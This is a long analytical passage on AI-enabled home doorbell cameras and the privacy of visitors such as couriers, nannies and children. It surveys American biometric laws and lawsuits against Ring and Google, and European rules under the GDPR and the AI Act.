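Adults often speak on children's behalf about home cameras. *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) asked adults to discuss imagined uses of smart cameras by parents, landlords and employers of domestic workers. In one scenario, cameras could allow "a whole new level of helicopter parenting". Such scenarios can show what adults value, but not what children notice or object to.

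The British domestic workers saw children's use of AI at home more closely, but their accounts are still those of adults. Some employers asked them to monitor what children, mostly aged six to 12, had said to an AI smart speaker. A child may confide in a speaker because no adult is listening, but a nanny may later read the questions on the parents' instructions. One worker who reviewed a child's questions felt that she was intruding on the child's privacy as well as her own. Workers also feared that the parents would blame them if something went wrong.

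Parents have good reason to monitor a very young child, who cannot report that a carer was rough. Camera footage may be the only evidence. That reason weakens as children become able to speak for themselves and want some life outside their parents' view. If a parent can ask the camera's AI when a 15-year-old came home and with whom, the teenager no longer decides whether to tell them. The answer also covers any friend who came home with the teenager.

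Parents can keep control of the camera long after their children grow up. One British domestic worker said only their father could manage, delete or share recordings from the family's cameras. The worker attributed this to culture, since the father saw himself as head of the family.

### Recorded, named, described, judged and shared

Bystanders have several different complaints about home cameras, some of them unrelated to whether the camera records. Householders who hear that a visitor "doesn't like the camera" may not realise they have choices besides keeping it or taking it down.

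Objections to recording depend mostly on where the camera is. Workers object strongly to cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, but many accept them in a hallway, and some couriers welcome them at the door. Even people who accept being recorded may object to the footage being shared. One British worker understood monitoring for security but said that broadcasting her work online without consent would violate her privacy. Most of the American drivers thought using doorbell footage for public shaming was unacceptable, according to Entrepreneur's *Report Reveals Controversy Surrounding Video Doorbells*. Neither objection depends on AI, so the older research is still useful.

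There is less direct evidence about naming. *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* (Hale, 2026) reports a class action lawsuit in June over Ring's collection of visitors' face data. The lawsuit shows that some people object strongly enough to sue, but not how many others agree. Two of the British domestic workers had limited or disabled face recognition on their own cameras after their experiences in employers' homes.

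Research since AI descriptions became common has covered people's fear of being judged better than their reactions to being described. The British workers feared that employers would treat automated alerts as evidence of laziness, and the food couriers changed their movements to avoid suspicion. But the workers were worried mainly about crying detection, motion detection and stored histories, and the couriers were reacting to a tracking screen. Neither group was responding to written descriptions of what they had done. Researchers could learn more by showing cleaners and couriers a home camera's descriptions of them and asking which ones they would want to correct.

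## Does American law require a visitor's consent to a face scan?

No federal statute requires a company to get a visitor's consent before a doorbell scans their face, so a visitor's rights depend mostly on the state. Illinois requires written consent and lets the visitor sue. Several other states have weaker rules, most of which only a state official can enforce, and some of those rules exclude people who come to the door for work, such as couriers.

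### Written consent in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects "biometric identifiers", meaning retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a case about Google Photos, a federal judge in Chicago rejected companies' argument that faceprints computed from photographs should be exempt too. The same reasoning should apply to a doorbell camera, which computes faceprints from video frames.

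Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be signed electronically. A parent or other legal representative can sign for a child. A courier would have to sign a form before coming within range of the camera, and no doorbell maker has a practical way to arrange that.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for their actual losses if those are higher. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. This matters to bystanders such as couriers, who would struggle to show that a faceprint had harmed them.

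The same court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) that every scan was a separate violation. Under that ruling, a courier whose face a company had negligently scanned on 200 visits could have claimed $200,000. In August 2024, the Illinois General Assembly limited each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method, which reduces the courier's claim to $1,000. Negligently scanning a million people could still cost a company $1 billion.

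Ring and Google have both switched off face recognition in Illinois, so the law protects couriers there even if they never sue or know it exists. The drawback for householders is that an Illinois doorbell from either company can't recognise anyone, even a sister who is willing to sign a consent form.

### Weaker rules elsewhere

| Place | Main rule on face data | Who can enforce it | Ring's face recognition |
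|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written notice and a written release before collection | The person scanned | Off |
| Texas | Notice and consent before capture for a commercial purpose | Attorney general | Off |
| Washington | Notice, consent or an opt-out under a 2017 law; a 2023 health data law generally requires consent | Attorney general; individuals can also sue under the 2023 law | Available |
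| Colorado | Consent, with notice of the purpose and retention period | Attorney general and district attorneys | Available |
| Maryland | Collection only if strictly necessary for something the person scanned has requested | Attorney general | Available |
| Portland, Oregon | No face recognition by private entities in places open to the public | The person harmed | Off |

Texas law comes closest to Illinois's. The Texas attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, but a courier who objects to a scan can only complain to the attorney general, who may not act.

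Washington's 2017 law excludes data generated from photographs and video, the source of a doorbell's faceprints, and exempts some security purposes, including preventing theft. The state's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is more promising for visitors because it counts biometric data as health data and lets individuals sue. But it does not protect people acting in an employment context, so a dinner guest may have a claim that a delivery courier does not.

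Colorado and Maryland also exclude people acting in a commercial or employment context from their general definitions of a consumer. Legislators probably wrote these exclusions with office records and business contacts in mind, but at a front door the exclusions remove protection from couriers and cleaners, who have the least choice about being there.

Maryland's rule is in one respect the strictest on scanning guests. A company may collect face data only if it needs the data for a product or service requested by the person the data describes. A guest who rings a doorbell has not asked the camera to recognise them, so the rule, read literally, would forbid the scan. Yet Ring does not list Maryland among the places where its face recognition feature is unavailable.

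Portland's ordinance bans face recognition in shops, restaurants and other public accommodations but exempts private residences. Ring's decision to switch the feature off across the city therefore seems to go further than the ordinance requires, possibly because small businesses also use Ring cameras and one citywide rule is simpler than checking whether each camera is at a home or a business.

EFF's *Ring's Face Scan Plan*, published before the feature launched, argued that many American biometric laws require a company to get affirmative consent before running face recognition. It urged state regulators to act wherever individuals cannot sue. In those states, enforcement depends on whether the attorney general chooses to pursue a case.

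Texas's attorney general sued Google in 2022 for capturing faces and voices without consent, and Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion to settle that case and two others, about location tracking and private browsing. According to the attorney general's announcement, the biometric claims covered the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera that recognises members of the household, as well as Google Photos and Google Assistant. Google admitted no wrongdoing and said it did not have to change its products. The settlement shows that breaking a biometric privacy law can be expensive, but no court decided the case, so it doesn't establish whether scanning a stranger at a door is illegal in Texas.

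### Who collects the faceprint?

A consent law applies to whoever collects the data. With a doorbell camera, that person or business could be the householder or the company. The householder turns the feature on and decides which faces to name. The company writes the software, computes the faceprint and, in Ring's case, stores it.

Ring makes the householder responsible for consent. That may settle the householder's duties to the company, but a courier is not a party to their agreement and gives up no rights under it.

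The Illinois act applies to any "private entity", which includes an individual, and has no exception for households. An Illinois householder who gets around the makers' restrictions by installing their own face recognition software could therefore owe a visitor $1,000, though few couriers seem likely to sue a family over this.

Whether the company is also responsible may depend on where the data is stored. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over the fingerprint and face data used to unlock iPhones. The court found that although Apple had supplied the tools, it had neither possessed nor collected the data, because the data stayed on users' own devices and under their control.

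Google could use this reasoning for its newer Nest cameras, although their use of the cloud for "cleanup" complicates the argument. Ring would find it much harder because it does everything in the cloud. The iPhone owners in *Barnett* had also chosen to scan their own faces, whereas a courier's faceprint is stored on a device that somebody else controls. If Google did not collect the faceprint, the householder most likely did.

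Who counts as the collector also affects how much a courier can recover. Suppose a courier in Illinois passed eight face-scanning cameras in a shift, all made by one company. If the company were the only collector, the 2024 limit would probably allow the courier one payment of $1,000. If each householder were a collector, the courier could have a separate claim against each of the eight.

The Illinois act allows for more than one collector of the same face scan. It forbids a private entity to "collect, capture" or "otherwise obtain" a biometric identifier without a release, and a householder and a cloud company can both do that. Holding the company responsible is more practical, because it designed the analysis and can change it on every camera at once.

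### Faces that match nobody

Even if a company does collect the data, it may argue that a stranger's faceprint identifies no one. Meta won on this point in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software computed a string of numbers, which Meta called a face signature, for each face in a photograph. It compared each signature with stored templates of users who had allowed this, to suggest whom to tag. It did not keep the signatures.

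The trial judge had ruled for Meta partly because the company could not reasonably get consent from strangers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that reasoning and held that the Illinois act protects everyone whose biometric data a company collects, whether or not they use its product. But the court still ruled against Zellmer. It held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone, and Meta's evidence was that a non-user's face signature could not.

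The first half of the decision helps couriers, because a maker can't use the difficulty of asking strangers for consent as an excuse. The second half would help the maker of a doorbell that compared the courier's face with the enrolled faces, found no match and immediately deleted the faceprint. The comparison would show only that the courier was not Chris or the householder's sister.

Ring keeps unmatched faceprints, so its system can recognise the courier the following week. Meta could not have done this with the signatures it discarded. Once the householder names the profile "Tuesday courier", the faceprint identifies someone.

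Ring would have a weak argument if it replied that a nameless faceprint identifies nobody until the householder adds a name, because the company keeps the faceprint so that the camera can recognise the person again. People can also identify someone without knowing their name, as a witness does when picking a suspect out of a line-up. *Zellmer* therefore gives a company a good defence if its camera deletes strangers' faceprints at once, but probably not if it stores them in a library.

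In any case, the decision has limited reach. Illinois's own courts do not have to follow its interpretation of the Illinois statute, and the main doorbell lawsuits rely on other laws.

### The lawsuit against Ring

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Seattle on 1 June 2026. In *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), he alleges that Ring collected his face data when he visited the homes of friends and relatives, and that it still has his faceprint. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature has collected, with a subclass for Virginia.

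Virginia has no equivalent of the Illinois act, so Sigwalt's lawyers based their case on broader laws. They argue that scanning visitors without consent is an unfair and deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection law. They also rely on a law against using someone's name or picture for trade without written consent, a computer crime law that forbids examining identifying information without authority, and the common law on intruding into private affairs. The plaintiffs' law firm, Hagens Berman, adds negligence and unjust enrichment.

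Some of these claims are weak. The law on names and pictures is better suited to an advertiser who puts a stranger's photograph on a poster than to a company that computes a private faceprint. The intrusion claim is doubtful in Virginia itself, where the state's Supreme Court observed in *WJLA-TV v. Levin* (2002) that the legislature had adopted only one of the four traditional privacy claims, the one about names and pictures. Other states do recognise intrusion, and the plaintiffs there could cite *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held that creating a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs.

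The evidence of financial loss is also weak. The complaint values a person's face data at between $20 and $134, using industry figures on operating savings and fraud prevention. Those figures may indicate what face recognition saves a business, but Sigwalt could not have sold his faceprint for that amount, and Ring did not stop him from selling it elsewhere. The complaint also cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey as evidence that Americans object to the technology, but the survey was of people in Britain.

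MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026) reported an amended complaint on 8 June. Hagens Berman now lists the case under a new name, *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC*, before Judge Kymberly Evanson.

### Amazon's reply

In September, Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case. Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, reported Amazon's arguments that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that legislators did not authorise.

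People who sue in federal court must show an injury of their own. Sigwalt's original complaint named no house, date or camera, so Amazon had a fair point. But the evidence he would need is in an app on someone else's phone, and Ring may already have deleted it. Ring told EFF that it cannot list the cameras that have detected a particular person, so that person will find it very hard to learn who has scanned them.

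Sigwalt is better placed than most bystanders because he can ask his friends to open the Ring app and look for his face. A courier who delivers to 150 households could hardly ask the same of each one. If the court requires this kind of proof at the outset, invited guests may be able to sue while strangers on the pavement cannot.

The original complaint offers a partial answer. The lawyers who filed it point out that the feature has to examine every face that enters the camera's view, so anyone who came close enough to a camera with the feature on must have had their face scanned. This is convincing once a plaintiff can identify one such camera. They also assert that Amazon's records can identify the members of the class, but that is hard to reconcile with what Ring told EFF.

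Amazon made a similar argument in an earlier case, in which Michelle Wise sued Ring under the Illinois act, alleging that it had collected face scans of visitors and passers-by. According to MediaPost's *Amazon Must Face Biometric Privacy Claims Over Ring Doorbells*, Amazon argued that Wise could never identify the people she wanted to represent, and a spokesperson said none of Ring's products had facial recognition. Judge John Coughenour refused to dismiss the case in August 2022 (White and Edwards, 2022). Ring now has facial recognition, but the new plaintiffs, unlike Wise, are not relying on a statute written for faceprints.

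This makes Amazon's second argument the more dangerous one for them. Virginia has a data protection law that requires consent for sensitive data, and Sigwalt's complaint relies on it as part of the consumer protection claim. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, and the legislature expressly barred its use as the basis for private lawsuits under other laws. Its definition of biometric data also excludes data generated from video. Allowing the claim would give Sigwalt a right that Virginia's legislators considered and refused.

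The plaintiffs' best response is that general laws against unfair practices exist for conduct no legislator foresaw. They cite a policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, under which secret and unexpected collection of biometric data can be an unfair practice. A courier could reasonably say they did not expect a doorbell to scan their face. The plaintiffs also stress that Ring switched the feature off in Illinois and Texas and so could do the same elsewhere. This shows that Ring can protect bystanders, but not that Virginia law requires it to.

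Amazon seems to have the stronger argument on the Virginia claims. The case against Amazon is also weak on whose face the camera scanned, but better facts could fix that. SmarterArticles still described the case as a proposed class action in early November, and there appears to be no reported ruling on Amazon's motion as of early December 2026.

### The lawsuits against Google

Google faces three similar lawsuits in northern California. Virginia residents brought the first, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that this case, *Fennessy*, began on 29 June 2026, followed by *Trevino* on 1 July and *Miller* on 17 July. On 4 September Judge Edward Davila combined them as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and gave the plaintiffs until 19 October to file a single amended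 complaint.

The plaintiff in *Miller* lives in California and says Nest cameras captured her face as she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes. She alleges that Google's system creates a faceprint of everyone who comes into view, stores it whether or not it matches a saved face, and links repeated sightings of the same person. She also says Google does not disclose how long it keeps unfamiliar faces. She seeks more than $5 million for a nationwide class and a California subclass.

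If these allegations are right, the *Zellmer* defence is fairly weak here, because a system that links one visit to the next keeps data that can single a person out. Google's best defence may be the one Apple used in *Barnett*, that the data stays on the customer's camera. That defence would be weaker for the older Nest models that store face data in the cloud, so the outcome could depend on which model each customer had installed.

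Levine listed no ruling on the merits and no settlement as of 3 October. No judge has yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected.

Meta faces a related claim over its smart glasses. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of consumers have accused the company of storing private videos to train its AI, and have added claims for bystanders who never agreed to be recorded. Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg, writing in Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, think the case raises the question of whether privacy law adequately protects people who do not use a product. A ruling for those bystanders would encourage the doorbell plaintiffs, although the devices differ because glasses move with their wearer and a doorbell films the same few metres every day.

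### Federal regulators and children

The FTC (2023) sued Ring, mainly on behalf of its customers, under the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had failed to stop hackers from taking over cameras. Tom's Guide's *Ring's new 'Familiar Faces' AI feature* gives the settlement as $5.8 million. The settlement also required Ring to delete face data it had obtained before 2018, which probably included some visitors' faces. But the case was not about whether Ring needed a visitor's permission to analyse the videos. Individuals cannot sue under this federal law.

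The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which the FTC enforces through a detailed rule, protects children under 13. An online service must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information if the service is directed at children or the company actually knows it is collecting information from a child.

In 2025 the FTC added biometric identifiers such as faceprints, voiceprints and gait patterns to the rule's definition of personal information, which already covered photographs and videos of children. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A toy that recognises its owner's face now clearly falls under the rule.

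The amendment probably does not protect a child who merely walks past a doorbell camera. Congress wrote the law for companies that collect information about the "users of or visitors to" a website or online service, and a child who comes to the door is visiting a house rather than a website. Doorbells are also not directed at children, and the company will usually not know the child's age.

If a vision-language model writes "Child leaves bicycle by gate", a parent could still argue that the company knows it is recording a child, because its own software has classified the person as one. But it is doubtful that an automatic guess in one sentence amounts to actual knowledge, and the child would still not be a user of the service. The argument is somewhat stronger for a child who lives in the house, uses the app's speaker or display, and has a face saved under their own name.

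Sigwalt's complaint alleges that Ring has no established policy on collecting face data from minors who pass its doorbell cameras. In *Miller*, the plaintiff alleges that Google has no system to identify and exclude children or to obtain their parents' consent. Even to exclude a child, such a system would have to analyse the child's face to guess their age. It could do this before computing a faceprint and stop if the person seemed young, which would at least keep the child out of the library. It would also make mistakes with teenagers and small adults.

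Illinois has a simpler rule for children. It requires a release from a parent or other representative, regardless of what the child was doing at the door. A resident's daughter could have a signed release, but a friend who comes home with her would need one from the friend's own parents.

### Does a law about faceprints cover a written description?

Every statute discussed so far was written to regulate measurements of the body, but a home camera assistant can reveal a great deal without taking any. The Illinois act excludes "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". A sentence such as "Tall man with grey hair leaves package on porch" therefore needs no release, even if the system stores it for months and the householder knows who the man is.

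The answer may change if the system used face recognition to name the visitor, because Illinois also protects "biometric information", which is any information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone, however a company converts or shares it. "Chris leaves package on porch" arguably fits this definition if the system found the name by matching Chris's face. "Man in green jacket leaves package on porch" does not, even if the householder can tell from the jacket that the man is Chris.

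Google uses clothing and body size to recognise people. The Illinois act lists scans of the hand and face but not of a person's build, and clothing is not part of the body, so the act might not cover a system that recognised a courier by uniform and height alone. Colorado's definition is broader. It covers data from physical or behavioural characteristics that a company can use to identify someone, so a measurement of build or gait could qualify.

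General data protection laws in Virginia and Colorado cover more, because they define personal data to include information that a company can reasonably link to an identifiable person. That could include months of entries about the same dog walker. Consumers can ask the company to send them a copy of this data or delete it. But the company does not need consent to write ordinary descriptions, and the laws do not regulate the householder. A dog walker on the job also may not count as a consumer.

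The lawsuits may eventually test some of this. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* quotes a later Nest complaint alleging an intrusion that "goes beyond scanning faces". For now, an American company that wants to avoid the biometric laws could switch off face recognition and keep the descriptions. The courier would no longer have a faceprint on file, but the householder could still search for every visit by the person in the brown uniform and read the model's description of each one.

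## What do European and British law ask of the householder and the maker?

A householder in Europe can usually film visitors without their consent, but can rarely run face recognition on them without it. Both rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Britain kept a very similar version after leaving the EU. Unlike the American biometric statutes, the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including ordinary video and written descriptions. It also makes no exception for people at work, so a courier has the same rights as a dinner guest.

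### When a home camera stops being a private matter

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". This household exemption lets people keep an address book or film a holiday without taking on the duties of a company. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited the exemption for home cameras in *Ryneš* (2014).

After unknown people had attacked his family for several years and repeatedly broken their windows, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his home in the Czech Republic. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. According to the judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*, someone broke another window with a catapult within two days, and the footage helped to identify two suspects. One of them asked whether the camera was lawful. The Czech data protection office found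 that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people in the street and at the house opposite without their consent and without telling them.

The Court held that the exemption did not cover a camera that filmed even part of a public space, but it did not hold that the camera was unlawful. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), emphasised that the law still allowed for Ryneš's interest in protecting his family and home. The ruling therefore gives a householder duties towards the people in the street without obliging anyone to take a camera down.

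Unlike Ryneš's camera, a doorbell usually records only when something moves. This looks like a weak argument for treating doorbells differently, because the Court's reasoning depended on where the camera pointed. A householder could still point to *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The guidelines mention "constant recording" when explaining the ruling. *Home CCTV systems*, from Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the rules to smart doorbells. In its example of a camera in a shared hallway, recording only some of the time reduces the intrusion, but the owner still has to follow the rules.

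It is less certain whether the exemption applies indoors. The EDPB accepts that a camera in a fenced garden is exempt if only the family regularly goes there. For cameras inside a home, it considers whether the householder has a personal relationship with the people filmed, whether the scale of filming suggests professional activity, and how badly the filming could affect them. A nanny is an employee and could lose her job over a clip, so a householder who films her should not count on the exemption.

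Technology companies wanted a more lenient approach. Their trade association, DIGITALEUROPE, asked the EDPB in its *Response to EDPB consultation on video devices* (2019) to simplify how the rules apply, beginning with the household exemption. The EDPB kept its narrow reading of the exemption in the final guidelines and repeated it in *Video devices & data protection* (April 2026).

### Fairhurst v. Woodard

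In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), the County Court at Oxford applied these rules to a dispute between two neighbours, Mary Fairhurst and Jon Woodard. Woodard had a Ring doorbell by his front door and a Ring camera on his shed, facing a shared car park. In April 2019 a group of men stole the shed camera, and he believed they had come for his car. He replaced the camera and put a second one on another neighbour's wall, pointing down the shared driveway beside Fairhurst's house. He also kept a Nest camera on his windowsill.

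When Fairhurst asked about the driveway camera, Woodard told her it was a dummy, but the judge found that it worked. Woodard also sent her two pictures of herself beside his car and said they showed "suspicious behaviour" that he had reported to the police. The judge found that Woodard had recognised her and had reported nothing. Fairhurst left home that day and had not moved back by the time of the trial.

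Judge Melissa Clarke ruled that the doorbell's video was lawful but the driveway camera's was not. The doorbell would normally film Fairhurst only incidentally, as she walked past on a public street, and Woodard's interest in protecting his home outweighed that intrusion. The driveway camera filmed none of Woodard's own property. It covered Fairhurst's side gate, garden and parking spaces, when a camera focused on his cars would have protected them.

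She found the sound recordings from the doorbell, the shed camera and the driveway camera all unlawful. The microphones picked up sound from well outside the cameras' view, up to 40 feet away according to the Gazette, a local newspaper, so they could record people who did not know the devices were there. Woodard could have prevented crime largely without sound. This finding matters more now that home camera assistants also use sound to write descriptions.

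Fairhurst won her claims for harassment and breach of data protection law. The judge left compensation to a later hearing, so this judgment did not award the £100,000 reported in the press. Fairhurst lost her nuisance claim over the filming because a binding Court of Appeal decision held that overlooking a neighbour's property could not be a nuisance. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2023, so a neighbour under intense observation might now have a stronger nuisance claim.

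The case is a useful guide, but county court decisions do not bind other courts. Woodard's dishonesty also hurt his case, because the law requires people to be open about how they use data. An honest householder with the same cameras would probably still have lost on the driveway and sound recordings, because the judge decided those points on whether Woodard needed them. None of the arguments in the judgment concerned face recognition.

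### The ordinary duties of a camera owner

The ICO expects a householder who films beyond their boundary to have a clear reason, capture no more than necessary, put up a sign or otherwise tell people, and delete footage regularly. Anyone in the footage can ask for a copy, which the householder must usually provide within a month. They can also object, and the householder must then stop recording them unless there is a strong reason not to. The ICO says owners will "rarely" need consent, because protecting a home usually gives them a legitimate interest in filming.

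The EDPB is stricter about that interest. It wants evidence of a real danger, such as past damage or incidents nearby, and says the need for a camera generally ends at the property boundary. It adds in its April summary that a few days' storage is often enough, since owners can generally detect damage within one or two days. A family away for a fortnight has a good reason to keep footage longer, but it is hard to see why they would need the six months that Ring allows.

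AI search may make it easier to enforce the duty to give people copies of footage of themselves. The EDPB accepts that an owner may be unable to find one person in a large amount of unsearchable footage, so people who want a copy should say roughly when they were there. A householder who can find every visit by a dog walker in a few seconds would struggle to justify refusing the dog walker a copy on the grounds that the clips are too difficult to find.

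### Why a faceprint needs explicit consent

The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone. According to the EDPB, the data must concern a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, result from specific technical processing, and be used for the purpose of uniquely identifying that person. A faceprint that the system compares with a library of enrolled faces meets all three conditions, but ordinary video of a courier does not.

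Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A legitimate interest, which justified the video from Woodard's doorbell, is not on the list. One exception covers data that people have plainly made public themselves, but the EDPB says that walking into a camera's view does not count. Another covers uses needed to protect someone's life, which might apply in an emergency but not to routine deliveries. British law also has an exception for preventing crime, but a householder who wants an alert reading "Mum at Front Door" would struggle to meet its strict conditions. Explicit consent is usually the only exception left.

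The EDPB gives the example of a hotel whose system closely resembles a doorbell camera. The hotel recognises VIP guests who have agreed to it, so the manager can greet them. The board considers this unlawful unless every other guest whom the system scans has agreed too. In another example, a shop scans customers' faces to tailor advertising. Deleting the faceprints of customers who haven't consented, however quickly, does not make scanning them lawful. An American company may be able to defend itself by showing that it immediately discarded a stranger's faceprint, but on the EDPB's reading that defence would fail in Europe.

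This consent is almost impossible to obtain at a doorbell, because the visitor must give it before the scan and it must be informed, specific and freely given. A sign on the gate is not enough, because the EDPB does not treat entering a marked area as consent. Some people also cannot refuse freely, since a courier who refuses cannot deliver the parcel and a nanny may fear for her job. Because employees may fear the consequences of refusing, the EDPB says employers should not rely on their consent in most cases.

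The guidelines do describe a lawful way to use face recognition at an entrance. People who have agreed to it start the scan themselves, for instance by pressing a button, and everyone else can get in another way. A doorbell could have a separate button that the householder's sister, for example, might use, but the householder would lose the automatic alerts that made the feature attractive.

### Who is the controller?

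Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. Nobody disputed that Woodard was the controller of his cameras' footage, but he had not switched on a face recognition system that Amazon designed and runs.

In That Privacy Guy's *Amazon Ring Familiar Faces is textbook example for ECD*, the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff argues that Amazon is a controller too. Amazon chose to analyse faces in the cloud, set how long to keep unnamed ones and limited the library to 50 people. The householder decides little except whom to name. Hanff relies on Court of Justice rulings that two parties can be joint controllers without equal responsibility.

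*Fashion ID* (2019) is a close parallel to the doorbell camera. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The EU Court of Justice held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, though not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A householder who switches on face recognition similarly enables a company to collect data about strangers. On that reasoning, both the householder and the company would owe duties to the courier.

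Amazon could argue that it only provides a service, like a company that stores a customer's files, and that the householder decides whether to scan faces. This argument is reasonable for stored video but less convincing for faceprints, because the householder cannot shorten the 30 days for which Ring keeps an unnamed face or move the analysis onto the camera. No European court appears to have ruled on this argument for a doorbell.

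Amazon told Senator Markey that, apart from limited data sets such as beta trials, it does not use "its customers' biometric data" to train models. Hanff points out that most people at the door are not customers. Amazon may have meant every face in a customer's account, but if it used visitors' faces to improve its own product, it would be hard to call the company a mere processor for that purpose.

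The household exemption cannot protect the maker. According to the GDPR's introductory text, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. A company that analyses faces in its cloud therefore has duties even if the camera films only the householder's own hall.

A maker that stores face data on the camera, as Google does with newer Nest models, has a better argument that it is not the controller of that data. The GDPR does not impose a controller's duties on a company merely because it made the device. The householder may then be the only person the courier can complain to.

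### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems sold or used in the EU, mainly by placing duties on the companies that make them. It defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish who someone is, by comparing their biometric data with data in a database. A home camera does this when it compares a courier's face with 50 enrolled faces. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face falls outside the definition because the phone only verifies that the person is who they claim to be.

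The Act classifies remote biometric identification as high-risk. The term covers identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. A doorbell that recognises people as they come up the path arguably qualifies, although legislators mainly had larger systems in mind. Its maker would have to manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

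One of the Act's bans, which has applied since 2 February 2025, forbids AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Ring's feature adds faces from camera footage to a library without anyone choosing them first, so a lawyer could argue that the ban covers it. But "scraping" more naturally describes gathering faces in bulk from existing footage. A company that pooled the faces from all its customers' doorbells would be much closer to what the Act forbids. The better-known ban on live face recognition in public places applies only to law enforcement.

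The AI Act imposes almost no duties on the householder, because it exempts people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". This wording seems broader than the GDPR's household exemption, so a householder whose doorbell films the street could be a controller under the GDPR and still have no duties under the AI Act.

The Act also does little to regulate AI-written descriptions of people. Since 2 August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This rule helps a courier who hears an AI voice from the doorbell, but it does not require anyone to tell the courier when the doorbell silently writes a description of them.

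### A doorbell facing a shared path

Suppose a doorbell camera in a terrace faces a path that four households use, and at first it only records video. The path is not the householder's private space, so the household exemption does not apply. The householder still does not need consent if they have a legitimate interest, need the camera to serve it, and do not intrude too much on others. A householder who has had parcels stolen could probably justify filming the doorstep and a short stretch of path. Filming the next-door neighbour's gate, as Woodard's driveway camera did, would be much harder to justify. The householder should also mask any part of the picture they do not need, switch off long-range sound and put up a sign.

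The householder then turns on face recognition. Everyone who comes close enough to be scanned must already have given explicit consent, including the neighbours, their children and the courier. The other three households might agree, but a neighbour who refused could not reach their own front door without being scanned. The courier cannot consent before the scan happens. On the EDPB's interpretation, the feature is therefore unlawful at this door, no matter how useful the householder finds it or how quickly the system deletes unmatched faces.

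Finally, the householder turns off face recognition but keeps written descriptions. Double Tap's *Ring Launches First 4K Battery-Powered Video Doorbell with Familiar Faces* quotes an example from Ring's British service: "a person walking towards the door with a brown dog and a bag." If only one neighbour has a brown dog, the description is personal data about that neighbour. It is not biometric data, because the model has not measured anything to identify them. Similarly, the EDPB does not apply the special rules to a system that only sorts shoppers by age and gender without identifying them.

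The householder can therefore rely again on a legitimate interest, but must show that both the video and the descriptions are necessary. An alert about someone at the door may help prevent theft, but a searchable record of when the neighbour walks the dog does not, and the householder would struggle to justify keeping one for months. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so the neighbour could request correction of an entry that wrongly described them as taking a parcel.

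The stricter rules would apply again to some descriptions. According to the EDPB, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically sensitive data, but it becomes sensitive when it is used to deduce a person's health or political opinions. A model that wrote "neighbour appears unwell" would come close to doing this. If a description named the neighbour because the system had matched their face, the scan would again require consent.

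### Familiar Faces in Britain

Ring began offering Familiar Faces in Britain in April (Brown, 2026, *Your Ring doorbell just unlocked a clever upgrade*). It is unclear whether Ring offers it anywhere in the EU. In its British announcement, Amazon described much the same feature as in the United States and said the app gives householders information on getting visitors' explicit consent "as might be required by applicable laws", which understates the legal requirement for a British doorbell that scans strangers.

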